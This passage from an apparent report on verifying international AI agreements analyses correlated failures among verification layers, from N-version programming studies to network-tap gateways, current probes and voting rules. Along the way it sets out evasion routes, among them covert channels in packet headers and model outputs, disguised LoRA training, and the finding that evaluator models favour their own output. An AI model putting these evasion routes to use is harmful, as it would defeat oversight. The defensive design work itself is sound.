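Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave correct results on 99% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Drawing programmers from two universities didn't prevent shared faults, all of which, in the preliminary analysis, involved programs from both. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson attribute these errors to gaps in the programmers' understanding of mathematics, not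 to the specification.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, and three of his former students called the experiment's programming casual, its testing inadequate and its task too small. They pointed to their own study of six programs in six languages, which had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson quote these objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

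Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA study had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. In their own experiment, faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs, had still caused joint failures. They also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that it left little room for the programs to differ. Their strongest evidence was a NASA-led study of 20 programs, co-written by one of their critics. It used a development method close to UCLA's and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

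For a reviewer of verification layers, the point about unrelated faults matters most, because a dependency map wouldn't reveal joint failures of this kind.

Diversity still reduced failures substantially in the experiment. A single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and a majority vote among three failed on 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on roughly 0.0001%.

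### Cases that are hard for everyone

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explained why separately written programs might fail together. In its model, an input's difficulty, θ, is the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on it. In AI verification, θ is the chance that a given kind of layer misses a particular way of hiding a violation.

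Suppose two teams build such layers separately. For any one evasion, the two layers miss independently, so both miss with probability θ². Averaging over all evasions gives

$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

where $E$ stands for the average. The squared average is what the product rule gives, and the variance measures how much difficulty differs from one evasion to another. A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every evasion is equally hard. In this model, layers of the same kind are therefore independent only in that unlikely case, however carefully the teams keep apart.

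For example, suppose that 90% of evasions are easy to detect, and each layer misses them with probability 0.02. The other 10% are hard, and each layer misses them with probability 0.6. One layer alone misses 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 7.8%, of all evasions. The product rule says that two layers would both miss 0.6%, but the correct figure is

$$0.9 \times 0.02^2 + 0.1 \times 0.6^2 \approx 3.6\%$$

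If one layer misses an evasion, there is a 77% chance that the evasion was a hard one. The second layer therefore misses 47% of the evasions that got past the first, compared with 7.8% of all evasions.

The same reasoning applies to hardware, where operating conditions vary instead of inputs. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood (1996) credits the hardware version to a researcher named Hughes and gives the example of two emergency cooling pumps. If one fails to start, conditions are probably stressful, so the other is more likely to fail too. Two current sensors in an electrically noisy room could have the same problem.

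In the model, halving both layers' miss probability on the easy evasions barely changes the joint miss probability from 3.6%, but halving it on the hard ones reduces the joint figure to 0.9%. A development programme that tests mostly against easy evasions could therefore improve each layer's score and leave the combined system almost as weak as before.

Adding layers can increase the share of evasions missed if the Verifier waits for a majority to agree. With three layers like these, the majority misses 6.6% of evasions, and with five it misses 6.8%. Most layers miss a hard evasion, so a larger group is more likely to have a majority that misses it. If the Verifier acts on any single alarm, extra layers always reduce the misses.

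A Prover who knows which evasions are hard to detect will use only those. Each layer then misses 60% of violations, instead of the 7.8% that the Verifier measured. Because every violation is now equally hard to detect, the layers fail independently, so two layers both miss 36% of violations and three all miss 22%.

### Choosing methods with different hard cases

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to versions built by deliberately different methods. They showed that making different decisions during development is likely to produce programs that behave differently. If methods A and B have difficulties $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the joint miss is

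$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if evasions that are hard for one method to catch tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair does better than independent layers would. Littlewood calls the deliberate use of different methods "forced diversity" and notes that in theory it can do better than independence.

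The table uses the miss probabilities from the earlier example. For each method, 10% of evasions are still hard to detect, but the overlap between the methods' hard cases varies.

| Evasions that are hard for both methods | Both miss, averaged over all evasions | Both miss if the Prover picks the best evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (complete overlap) | 3.6% | 36% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 36% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 36% |
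| None | 0.3% | 1.2% |

An overlap of 1% gives the same joint miss rate as independence, and no overlap gives less than half that rate. Shrinking the overlap from 10% to 1% does nothing against a Prover who knows which evasions remain in it (last column), though a smaller overlap should be harder to find. To defend against such a Prover, designers should look for the evasions that defeat both methods and add a layer that detects them.

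### Programs written by AI agents

AI has made N-version programming cheap enough to repeat the 1986 experiment with AI systems writing the programs instead of students. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five AI coding systems, which used 23 models between them, and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 combinations of model and language, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 entry tests.

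On a million new inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that can contain three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which may be much larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

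Ron and colleagues still consider the technique useful because voting lowered the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of all the failures by individual programs came from a single bad program, with 10,469 failures, which a vote easily overrules.

Of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs, 68% never failed, but many of these could not have failed, because 27 of the 48 programs were flawless and any group with two flawless members is bound to get a perfect score. The other 7,000 groups had at least two faulty members, and 78% of them failed on some inputs. Voting was effective at removing unusual mistakes but not the common one.

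Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks, with 12 language models and 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain it would have brought if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%.

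Changing the model made more difference than changing the programming language, and changing the prompt made almost none. Joint failures were more frequent on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. This is bad for verification, because a Prover would look for such cases. Many of the 12 models were small or already old by 2026, so the percentages may not apply to leading models.

### Several AI auditors

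A Verifier might use AI models to search tap logs for anomalies or to check whether a training program matches its declaration. Three such models may not give independent opinions, even if they come from different companies, because they may have learned from much of the same public text and code.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Goel and colleagues that models' mistakes were becoming more correlated as their capabilities rose. If so, replacing each auditor with a stronger model would reduce mistakes but make a larger share of them common to all the auditors. The paper also cites Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models used as evaluators recognise and favour their own output. An auditor from the same family as the model that wrote the Prover's code may therefore be a poor choice.

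Ghanem proposes a way to measure the dependence between a model that writes code and a model that checks it. Researchers divide the rate at which the checker misses flaws in the writer's code by the rate at which it misses flaws from other sources. If the checker misses 30% of the flaws in the writer's code and 10% of the others, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. A Verifier could run this test with planted violations before choosing its auditors.

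None of this work tested AI auditors on evidence from an AI agreement, and finding someone else's violation may differ from writing a correct program. Still, the results don't support multiplying the miss probabilities of several AI auditors, and they suggest that giving one model three different prompts would add very little.

An AI auditor is better paired with a check that doesn't rely on a model's judgement. For example, a trusted cluster can rerun part of a declared job and compare the numbers. The comparison has its own weaknesses, such as sensitivity to small rounding differences between chips, but it has no training data that could make it overlook a discrepancy in familiar-looking code.

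### What a current probe would add

Measuring different physical signals is a promising way to make layers differ, because disguising a job's power use may do nothing to disguise its network traffic. The electrical current probe that Kimpson tested caught nearly all hidden training, whether the training alternated with declared work, ran alongside it, or ran alone with its timing altered or its power limit lowered.

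The table compares Kimpson's results for the probe with what two other layers would likely detect, judging by their designs. Kimpson didn't compare the probe with other layers himself.

| Evasion | Current probe | Network tap between servers | Signed chip records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden training that stays inside one server | Detects it, in tests on one chip | Probably misses it, as little data crosses the cable | Detect it if they cover every job |
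| Hidden training with a stolen signing key | Detects it as before | Detects it if the job spans several servers | Miss it |
| Training while the Verifier records declared work for the monitor | Can miss it, and similar training later | Doesn't use the recording | Don't use the recording |
| A forbidden model answering users in place of a similar declared one | May miss it; untested | Detects it if reruns give different outputs | Detect it if they identify the model |
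| Declared training on forbidden data | Probably misses it | Detects it only through reruns | Detect it if they identify the data |

The probe would add most against forged chip records and against hidden training that produces little traffic between servers. A violation on thousands of chips would usually need a lot of communication, so the tap might detect it too. But a Prover could split some work, such as many small experiments, into jobs that each fit inside one server. The tap and its reruns are more useful if the forbidden job draws current much like the declared one.

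The last row is a hard case for both the probe and the tap. If someone has stolen the chips' signing keys, reruns are the only technical check left in the table, so buying a second brand of probe would be a poor use of money.

Designers can also get some diversity from a single sensor by analysing its data in different ways. Kimpson compared his monitor with classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to recognise training. The hardest training to separate from declared work ran alongside it with no limit on its share of the chip. Kimpson's monitor flagged all of this training, while a classifier that had learned from other recordings on the same chip flagged 0.6% of it.

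He also tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One missed this hidden training completely. The other caught it but also labelled all the declared prompt-reading work as training, which would make it useless as an alarm on its own.

A Prover can blind Kimpson's monitor by corrupting the recordings of declared work, but a classifier trained elsewhere doesn't depend on those recordings. Such a classifier could help screen the recordings before the monitor learns from them, although it would need a far lower false alarm rate on prompt reading.

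Other evasions may be hard for several kinds of analysis to detect. Low-rank adaptation is a low-compute form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights. Kimpson reports that when operators diluted it, detection fell to 43% in tests by Rahman and Tajdari, and to between 48% and 88% in tests by Gargiulo and Kulp. A separate test restored Gargiulo and Kulp's figure to at least 98% by using the same sensor to look for each update to the model, which the disguise had failed to hide. Kimpson's recordings didn't include diluted low-rank adaptation, so it is unclear whether his monitor would detect it.

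### Suppliers, teams and specifications

The choice of supplier matters if it changes how a device can fail. Separate foundries protect against one corrupt factory, but two sensors that measure the same current in the same way may still miss the same evasions. A current probe and a network tap from different suppliers would differ both in who made them and in what they measure.

Analysis teams need different methods as well as separate offices. In the 1986 experiment, a student with more than ten years of professional experience and a student with none, working 3,000 miles apart, made errors that caused failures on the same inputs. A Verifier that hires two teams and lets both choose the obvious method may get the same analysis twice. It could instead require one team to look for known signs of training in the power data and the other to compare traffic with reruns.

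The teams should also be free to use their own intermediate steps. UCLA's programs had to agree on intermediate results so that the computer could compare them, and Knight and Leveson argue that this made the programs' designs nearly identical. Verification teams that must label every minute of data in a common format might also end up with similar designs. They would only need to report whether they found a violation, where it was and how confident they are.

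The specification can cause a common-mode failure. If both teams define training as repeated updates to a model's weights, both might ignore a job that uses one model to generate data for training another, since the job updates no weights. If the agreement restricts such data, neither team will report the violation, even if their instruments are completely different.

One remedy is to have each team write its own detailed specification from the agreed rule. Knight and Leveson report that Ramamoorthy and colleagues did something similar in software, using two independent specifications, comparing them mathematically and correcting the differences before anyone wrote the programs. In another project, one person wrote all three specifications, so they differed only in language. For an AI agreement, people from different organisations should write the specifications and compare their interpretations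 of what the rule covers, without agreeing on how to detect violations.

### The price of being different

A layer that works differently from the first may be the better one to add even if it misses more evasions on its own. If a designer paired the current sensor from the earlier example, which misses 7.8% of evasions overall, with another of the same kind, the two would both miss 3.6%. A cruder method might miss 20% of evasions but be equally likely to miss an easy one or a hard one. Paired with the current sensor, it would leave 7.8% × 20%, or about 1.6%, missed by both. The cruder method would remain the better choice until its own miss rate reached about 47%.

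This calculation assumes that all evasions are equally hard for the crude method to detect, which designers would have to test. It also leaves out false alarms. A method that misses more violations may raise more false alarms too, which the Verifier has to investigate.

Every new kind of device needs its own security review. If the experts have 1,000 working days, they can spend all of them on one design or 500 on each of two. The second design may then contain a flaw that a longer review would have found. Its makers, software and keys also give the Prover new places to attack. Using two kinds of device is therefore most worthwhile if one is simple to check, as a power sensor may be.

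The Prover also has to reveal more. Taps expose network traffic, and reruns need the job's code and data. Kimpson's monitor requires inspectors to record every type of declared work on the Prover's own chips, with safeguards against hidden training during the recording. One visit may not be enough, since the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days when it relied on a short recording from a single day.

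The Verifier can limit this exposure by giving the power data to one team and the traffic data to the other. Fewer people then see each secret, and the teams can't drift towards the same analysis. But neither team can check the other's raw evidence, so if they disagree, someone with access to both datasets has to find out why.

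## Dividing the layers among parties that distrust each other

Two layers can measure different things and still fail together if one party builds, runs and checks both. Rival states can avoid this by each supplying one layer, since neither wants to help the other cheat. If a violation goes unnoticed only when both layers fail, a common-mode failure then requires either collusion between the rivals or two separate break-ins.

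It matters which party controls each element, because the Verifier worries about missing a violation, while the Prover worries that the monitoring equipment will leak its model weights, code or customers' data. A device under the Prover's control can guard those secrets, but it can't help catch the Prover's violations, because the Prover can program it to report none. For each element, a reviewer should therefore ask which party is harmed if it fails, and check that this party controls the element or can watch what it does.

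### A gateway with no jointly trusted processor

Cankaya and colleagues apply this idea to network taps. Their gateway sits where a data centre connects to the outside world and records a hash (a short fingerprint) of all data that enters or leaves. Changing a single bit of the data changes the hash completely, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.

The processor that computes the hashes has to read the Prover's traffic. Neither party will accept a processor that the other may have rigged, since the Verifier could make it leak the traffic and the Prover could make it forge the record. The design lets each side bring its own processor and watch the other's, so they don't need to find one that both accept.

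They watch through optical splitters, which copy the light in one fibre into another. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together. Cankaya points out in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that a splitter contains no transistors or firmware and that glass is transparent, so both sides can inspect it. Another simple part, an optical isolator, lets light through in only one direction, so the watching side can't send anything back.

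A packet of data leaving the site first passes through an active warden, a device that removes hidden messages from the packet's header. A sender can choose some header values and could use them to encode data. Using port 5000 to mean 0 and port 5001 to mean 1, for example, would smuggle out about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 requests a second. The warden replaces these values with random ones and keeps a table of the replacements so that replies still reach the right place. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could carry a message too.

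If one side chose the random values, it could hide a message in them, so both sides generate them together. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's, typically by sending a hash of it. The devices then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If the Prover picked 0110 and the Verifier picked 1010, the result is 1100. This result is random as long as at least one of the numbers was. The devices prepare these values in advance and use them in strict order. Each side checks through a splitter that the warden used the right value.

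The Verifier's processor then computes hashes of the packets' contents. Because it has seen the Prover's data, it is allowed to send its hashes out only on a dedicated fibre, and a splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything sent on it. The Prover computes the same hashes from its own records, so it would notice anything extra. A device controlled by the Prover also re-sends the hashes with new timing, in case the Verifier's processor is signalling through delays or changes in the light. The Verifier's processor uses another splitter to check that the Prover's device didn't alter the hashes.

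The Verifier ends up with a long list of hashes that it can't read. It can later pick some at random and require the Prover to submit the original data to a separate secure facility. If the Prover submits anything else, the hashes won't match. Even if only 0.1% of the Prover's records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of catching at least one.

If a hash covered only a very short piece of text, the Verifier could discover the Prover's text by hashing every likely word and looking for matches. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that each hash cover at least ten tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) or a batch of about 100 packets.

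The division of trust is incomplete, because the Prover can forge the record by corrupting only the Verifier's hash processor. The Prover's copy of the hashes won't help the Verifier detect this. In his later draft, Cankaya addresses the problem by building each tap from several small devices with separate supply chains, one of which may come from a third party. The Prover would then have to corrupt all of them at once and make them produce plausible hashes, since a gap in the record would raise suspicion. A Verifier trying to steal secrets would have to both rig a processor and find a way past the Prover's device.

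### What the gateway still assumes

The scheme depends on data leaving the building only through the gateway. If the Prover's staff lay one extra 100-gigabit-a-second fibre, they can send out a one-terabyte model in 80 seconds, and every hash in the Verifier's list would still be genuine. The splitters and the joint random numbers remove the need for a processor that both sides trust, but an unmonitored cable would still defeat this layer alone. Radio signals, power lines and even heat could also carry data out.

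Physical monitoring therefore has to be as strong as the electronics. Cankaya's draft calls for continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, the taps' cabling, the outer perimeter, and suspicious radio or sound emissions. Inspectors would also make random checks of the optical parts and any seals. Since the guards and cameras are a shared dependency, the parties have to divide control of them too, for example by having inspectors from different backgrounds watch one another.

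A Prover could also leak secrets through the gateway itself by hiding them in an AI model's answers. Rerunning a model doesn't always give exactly the same output, because of small rounding differences, so the Prover could send a message through its choice among the acceptable outputs. Cankaya and colleagues put the remaining capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips at full capacity, this comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. They regard this as by far the largest leak and the first one to fix. By comparison, faked hardware failures could carry only about one kilobit a day. The remedy is either to make the computation exactly repeatable or to have the warden add enough noise to obscure the message.

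The gateway is designed to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving, so it doesn't directly prevent the work itself. It also can't reveal a data centre that the Verifier doesn't know about. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the online version of Cankaya's draft, objected that the scheme needs at least chip tracking that both sides trust. The reply conceded that this is a very important problem but treated it as out of scope and more political than technical.

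Nobody has yet tested the complete gateway, but most of its parts have a track record. Stock exchanges already use similar taps to keep legally reliable records of trading. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Other ways to divide the work

Someone still has to examine the evidence that the gateway collects. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose a data centre that both sides have verified and that can analyse evidence without exposing the Prover's secrets. Simple, single-purpose verification devices in the Prover's own data centres would complement it. They think a serious effort could make rules on AI development and deployment in data centres verifiable this way within a few years. But if both sides approve the same machines, a flaw that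 both overlook defeats the whole facility. The shared data centre is a form of trusted cluster, and it needs further internal division to avoid becoming a single point of failure.

Cankaya would use at least three small clusters inside the Prover's data centre, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. Splitters give all three the same evidence, and each cluster reruns the declared job. A verdict is released only if all three agree, so a corrupt cluster can block a verdict but can't issue a false all-clear by itself. Any disagreement starts an investigation.

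If every data centre has its own set of these clusters, the Prover's secrets never leave the building, but there are more rooms to guard, and a leak of even a few bits from one of them could matter. A few shared facilities would be easier to guard, but sensitive data would have to travel to them.

The clusters also need fast AI chips for the reruns, and perhaps neither side has any that it fully trusts. In Cankaya's design, a small trusted computer gives the fast chip the inputs to a calculation but not the answer the Prover declared, so a rigged chip can't just copy that answer. However, the Prover supplies the inputs and might hide the answer in them for a rigged chip to find, so the choice of chip supplier still matters.

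Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are a proposal to attach to each AI chip a processor that reports or restricts what the chip does. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that if two blocs can't agree on one design, each could supply its own processor. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The part that compares the outputs needs protection from tampering, so each bloc would build an enclosure for it, one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost would be tolerable even if it raised security spending from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost.

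Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would have a strong incentive to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie wouldn't extend this swap to the special processors, because one bloc could hide a flaw in them and use it to restrict its rival's chips. They also consider requiring several parties to approve changes to the rules that the processors enforce, by consensus or by a supermajority. Requiring consensus prevents one corrupt approver from pushing through a harmful change, but it lets any one approver block an urgent repair.

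Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, divided a signing key in a similar way. Their prototype circuit board has 120 smart-card chips in groups of three, and the chips in each group come from different manufacturers. Each chip creates its own share of a key and keeps it secret. To sign a record, all three chips compute partial signatures, which a host computer adds together. The complete key never exists in one place, so it stays secret if at least one of the three chips is not compromised, or if all three are compromised but don't all work together. The technique added less than 1% to the computing needed for a signature.

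A network tap could use three such chips, one from the Prover's country, one from the Verifier's and one from elsewhere. One stolen share of the key would then not be enough to forge the tap's signature. But dividing the key doesn't guarantee that the records are true, because malware on the host computer could still send the chips a false record to sign.

| Arrangement | What the Prover has to corrupt to hide a violation | What one hostile party can do alone |
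|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The Verifier's hash processor, or the physical monitoring | Interrupt the record, which leaves a gap |
| Jointly verified data centre | A machine or program that both sides approved | Depends on how the parties divide control |
| Three clusters | The Verifier's cluster and the third party's | Block a verdict by disagreeing |
| Paired processors on AI chips | The rival bloc's processor, or the part that compares outputs | Lock the chip by disagreeing |
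| Divided signing key | The host computer, or all the chips that hold a share | Refuse to sign |

### Lessons from warhead inspections

Nuclear inspectors have long faced the same conflict between evidence and secrecy. Measuring an object's radiation can confirm that it is a warhead, but a detailed measurement would also reveal how the warhead works. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement and shows the inspectors only a yes or a no. The owner has to trust that the device reveals nothing else, and the inspectors have to trust that the answer is true.

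Cankaya cites two examples of electronics meant to be trusted by both sides. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect. TRIS used custom hardware for a single task, checking a compressed version of the radiation measurement. He concludes that three decades of work on such electronics have produced nothing more complex than extremely minimal chips. This is his main reason for dividing trust between the two sides' own processors.

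British and Norwegian specialists, who began working together in 2007, jointly designed an information barrier so that neither country had to accept a finished device from the other. Joint design lets both sides question every choice, but the device at the site might still differ from the design they agreed on.

Random selection can help with this. Suppose the host delivers ten identical devices, and the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take the other nine home to dismantle. They can't take home the one that measured the warhead, because it may have stored secrets. If the host has rigged one device, the inspectors have a 10% chance of using it and a 90% chance of taking it home. Rigging all ten guarantees a false measurement but gives the inspectors nine chances to find the change, if their tests can detect it.

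Aarne and Petrie propose using random selection throughout the production of AI security processors. Chips from each production line would go to randomly chosen testing facilities, and each customer would receive a random mix of devices. A corrupt factory then couldn't steer its altered chips to a friendly tester or a particular data centre.

In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype information barrier around the 6502, a processor used in home computers of the 1970s. The chip's makers could hardly have planted a backdoor for warhead inspections decades later, and it has only a few thousand transistors to examine. It is far too slow to hash a data centre's traffic or rerun an AI job, but it might still be able to compare the verdicts of three clusters, a simple task that would do a lot of damage if corrupted.

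*If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of Cankaya's scheme, describes a verification success that needed much less trust in electronics. For two decades, American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues from the nuclear record that the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements could be reduced to a level that arms control has managed before. This would take substantial preparation, including secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets.

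### How many devices have to agree

When several parties run their own devices, they have to decide in advance how many alarms count as a finding. Take three devices that each miss 10% of violations and each raise a false alarm in 1% of checks on a compliant Prover. If any one alarm counts, the product rule gives a miss rate of 0.1%, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a check is about 3%. If two devices have to agree, the Verifier misses a violation whenever at least two of the three do:

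$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

The false alarm rate then falls to about 0.03%. With 1,000 sites each checked once a month, false accusations drop from about 30 a month to about one every three or four months.

These figures assume that the devices are independent and that all three parties are honest. The last two columns of the table drop the assumption of honesty. In one, the Prover controls a device and keeps it silent. In the other, a party that wants to wreck the agreement controls a device and makes it raise an alarm at every check.

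| Rule | Missed violations | False alarms | Missed, if the Prover silences one device | False alarms, if a saboteur controls one device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm counts | 0.1% | 3% | 1% | 100% |
| Two must agree | 2.8% | 0.03% | 19% | 2% |
| All three must agree | 27% | 0.0001% | 100% | 0.01% |

If an alarm from any one of the three devices counts, the Verifier can tolerate a silenced device but not one rigged to raise false alarms. Requiring all three to agree protects against false alarms from one device, but lets a single silenced device hide every violation. Requiring two alarms limits both problems, but the miss rate rises from 2.8% to 19% if one of the devices belongs to the Prover, because that device will never report a violation and the other two must both detect it.

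The two-device rule also makes the neutral party an attractive target, because a Prover that controls both its own device and the neutral party's can always outvote the Verifier's. If one alarm were enough, the Verifier's device would still catch 90% of violations. The simplest correction is to exclude the Prover's device from votes on whether a violation occurred and use it only to protect the Prover's secrets.

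Cankaya's three clusters avoid some of this trouble because they must agree before they release any verdict, including an all-clear. If the Prover's cluster reports compliance and the other two report a violation, the disagreement triggers an investigation. This works like a rule in which any alarm counts, except that an alarm leads to an inquiry instead of an accusation. The parties still have to agree on what the investigators may see and who decides the outcome.

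Dependence between the devices does the most harm to each rule's main strength. Shared misses do proportionally more harm when any alarm counts, and shared false alarms do more when two devices must agree. If one fault makes all three devices raise a false alarm in the same 0.1% of checks, the two-device rule's false alarm rate quadruples to about 0.12%, and a rival's device appears to confirm the false accusation.

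### Shared suppliers and deliberate false alarms

Rivals may buy from the same company without realising it. In his draft, Cankaya tells each side to distrust any chip that it didn't make and assemble at home. This is hard to follow for advanced chips while TSMC makes nearly all of them, though the small trusted computers in his design could use older technology. To estimate the gateway's cost and speed, Cankaya and colleagues use two reprogrammable chips, the Virtex-7 and the Kintex UltraScale+. Both are from Xilinx, which AMD now owns, so two states that followed the example would share a supplier. Each state loads its own circuit into the chip after manufacture, so a saboteur at the factory would find it harder to know what to target, but a flaw in the chip's fixed parts could affect both states.

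A prototype can easily lack the diversity that its design calls for. SAFER PATH, a computing design that Cankaya cites, calls for physically different processors, but its prototype had 30 identical cores on one chip. Mavroudis and colleagues used chips from three manufacturers, but the chips all run the same program, and the team assumes that its developer is trustworthy. Their formula for the chance that a group of chips is secure relies on the product rule, so it doesn't account for a bug in the shared program.

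Rivals can share a blind spot even when they share no parts, as the separately written programs did. Shih and colleagues, whose team includes Chinese and Western researchers, discuss how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. Joint research would help each side accept the result, but any mistake in it would end up in both sides' equipment. The two states could share their requirements and the attacks they have found, but build their devices separately.

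Separate devices might also be harder to attack. Cankaya warns that an attacker can practise in secret on a replica of the verification system and wait to attack until the method is reliable. In his scheme, each side can keep the inside of its own processor private, because its rival needs to see only the inputs and outputs, so the Prover would have to practise without an exact copy. This is an advantage over a jointly designed device, whose plans both sides have, but privacy also means that fewer experts can look for flaws.

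Rivalry also gives no protection when the rivals want the same thing. If the United States and China both preferred to ignore a certain kind of military work, their separate devices could both leave it unreported. Aarne and Petrie note that countries outside the two blocs can trust a paired design only if they trust the blocs not to collude. Those countries would gain more from a third device under their own control than from one supplied by an ally of either bloc.

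Sabotage through false alarms may be the hardest problem to settle in advance. A mismatch between two clusters could mean that someone cheated, that a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or that the software misjudged an unusual case. A Prover that can blame every mismatch on a malfunction is less deterred from cheating, but a Verifier that treats every malfunction as cheating will soon destroy the agreement. A Verifier could also rig its device to leak information through deliberate faults, each of which can carry one bit.

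Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are normal, then setting a limit on them. Suppose the clusters perform 10,000 reruns a day and disagree by accident about once a month. If the parties agree to investigate after five disagreements in one month, accidents alone would trigger an investigation about once every 23 years. To stay below that limit, a saboteur could add only about three faults a month.

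With three clusters, investigators can also see whether one keeps disagreeing with the other two. That cluster may be faulty or hostile, but it may also have detected a violation that the other two missed because they share a flaw. Investigators should therefore rerun the disputed evidence on equipment that shares neither hardware nor software with the majority before they blame anyone.

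## Testing a claim that layers are independent

Designers who have separated the suppliers, methods and staff behind their layers will want each layer counted as independent, and a reviewer needs a way to check that claim. Nuclear inspectors, reactor regulators and chemical engineers already judge claims like this, and each group has a written test for doing so. All three tests apply to specified threats, so a designer who passed one would not have shown that two layers are independent in general.

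### The IAEA's rule for paired devices

IAEA inspectors can't watch every store of nuclear material all year, so they leave seals and cameras behind to show whether anyone has moved it. The agency calls this containment and surveillance. In its 2001 safeguards glossary, the IAEA distinguished a backup, which can be a device similar to the first, from a dual system. In a dual system, two devices must cover each plausible way of diverting the material, and they must be "functionally independent" and "not subject to a common tampering or failure mode". The IAEA's examples are two different types of seal, or seals combined with surveillance.

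Inspectors normally use dual systems where the material is difficult to verify, which lets them recheck it less often. They accept the result only if both devices worked as specified, both sets of data support the operator's declarations, and neither device shows signs of tampering. Even an interruption in the lighting can make a result unacceptable. Two cameras in the same room would be a poor pair because the interruption would blind both of them, whereas it would not affect a seal.

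The IAEA's 2022 glossary kept the purpose of dual systems but dropped the wording on independence. This omission doesn't show that inspectors have relaxed their practice. The glossary also requires the IAEA to validate how a system's components work together, even after validating each one separately. That requirement suits any stack of layers.

### Assuming that the shared failure has happened

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks what would still protect a reactor if a hidden design defect disabled every copy of a digital safety system. Its *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) guides the staff who review the answers. Most digital systems are too complex to test fully, and the NRC considers that traditional design analysis can't predict how likely such a failure is, but engineers can still work out its effects. The applicant therefore assumes the failure occurs during the events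 in the plant's accident analysis and shows how the plant would cope. The NRC calls this a defence-in-depth and diversity assessment.

If the failure poses a significant risk and nothing else adequately prevents or limits it, the plant needs a diverse means of protection. That protection may perform a different function from the failed system, and operators may work it by hand if they have enough time. But the company must document why it is "unlikely to be subject to the same" common-mode failure. For example, a separate backup system for shutting down the reactor counts only if the defect couldn't disable it too.

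The NRC also requires companies to consider defects that make a system act when it shouldn't. In AI verification, the equivalent is a shared fault that sets off false alarms in several layers. In its guidance, the NRC warns companies not to rely only on the score from a published method for measuring a system's diversity, because the method has not been benchmarked.

In the assessment, a company may analyse each accident separately, without assuming that a second one happens at the same time. That is reasonable for accidents but too lenient for an AI agreement, because a Prover can arrange for two failures to happen at the same time.

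### Criteria for a protection layer

Chemical engineers use layer of protection analysis to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards. They take one cause and one harmful consequence at a time and identify the safeguards between them. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Spotlight on Safety* sets three criteria for counting a safeguard as a layer. It must be effective, meaning that it prevents the harm when it works as designed, independent of "the initiating event and components of other layers of protection", and auditable.

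A protection layer must be independent of the initiating event, a requirement that is easy to overlook. If a faulty gauge causes a tank to overfill, an alarm that reads the same gauge isn't a protection layer. In an AI agreement, the initiating event is the Prover's decision to cheat, so any report that the Prover can edit without being detected fails this requirement, even if the report is accurate in ordinary operation.

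The audit requirement also rules out some layers. Baker and colleagues note that third parties would find national intelligence activities harder to verify. A government may reasonably rely on its own intelligence, but it can't expect a joint body to credit a layer that nobody else is allowed to examine.

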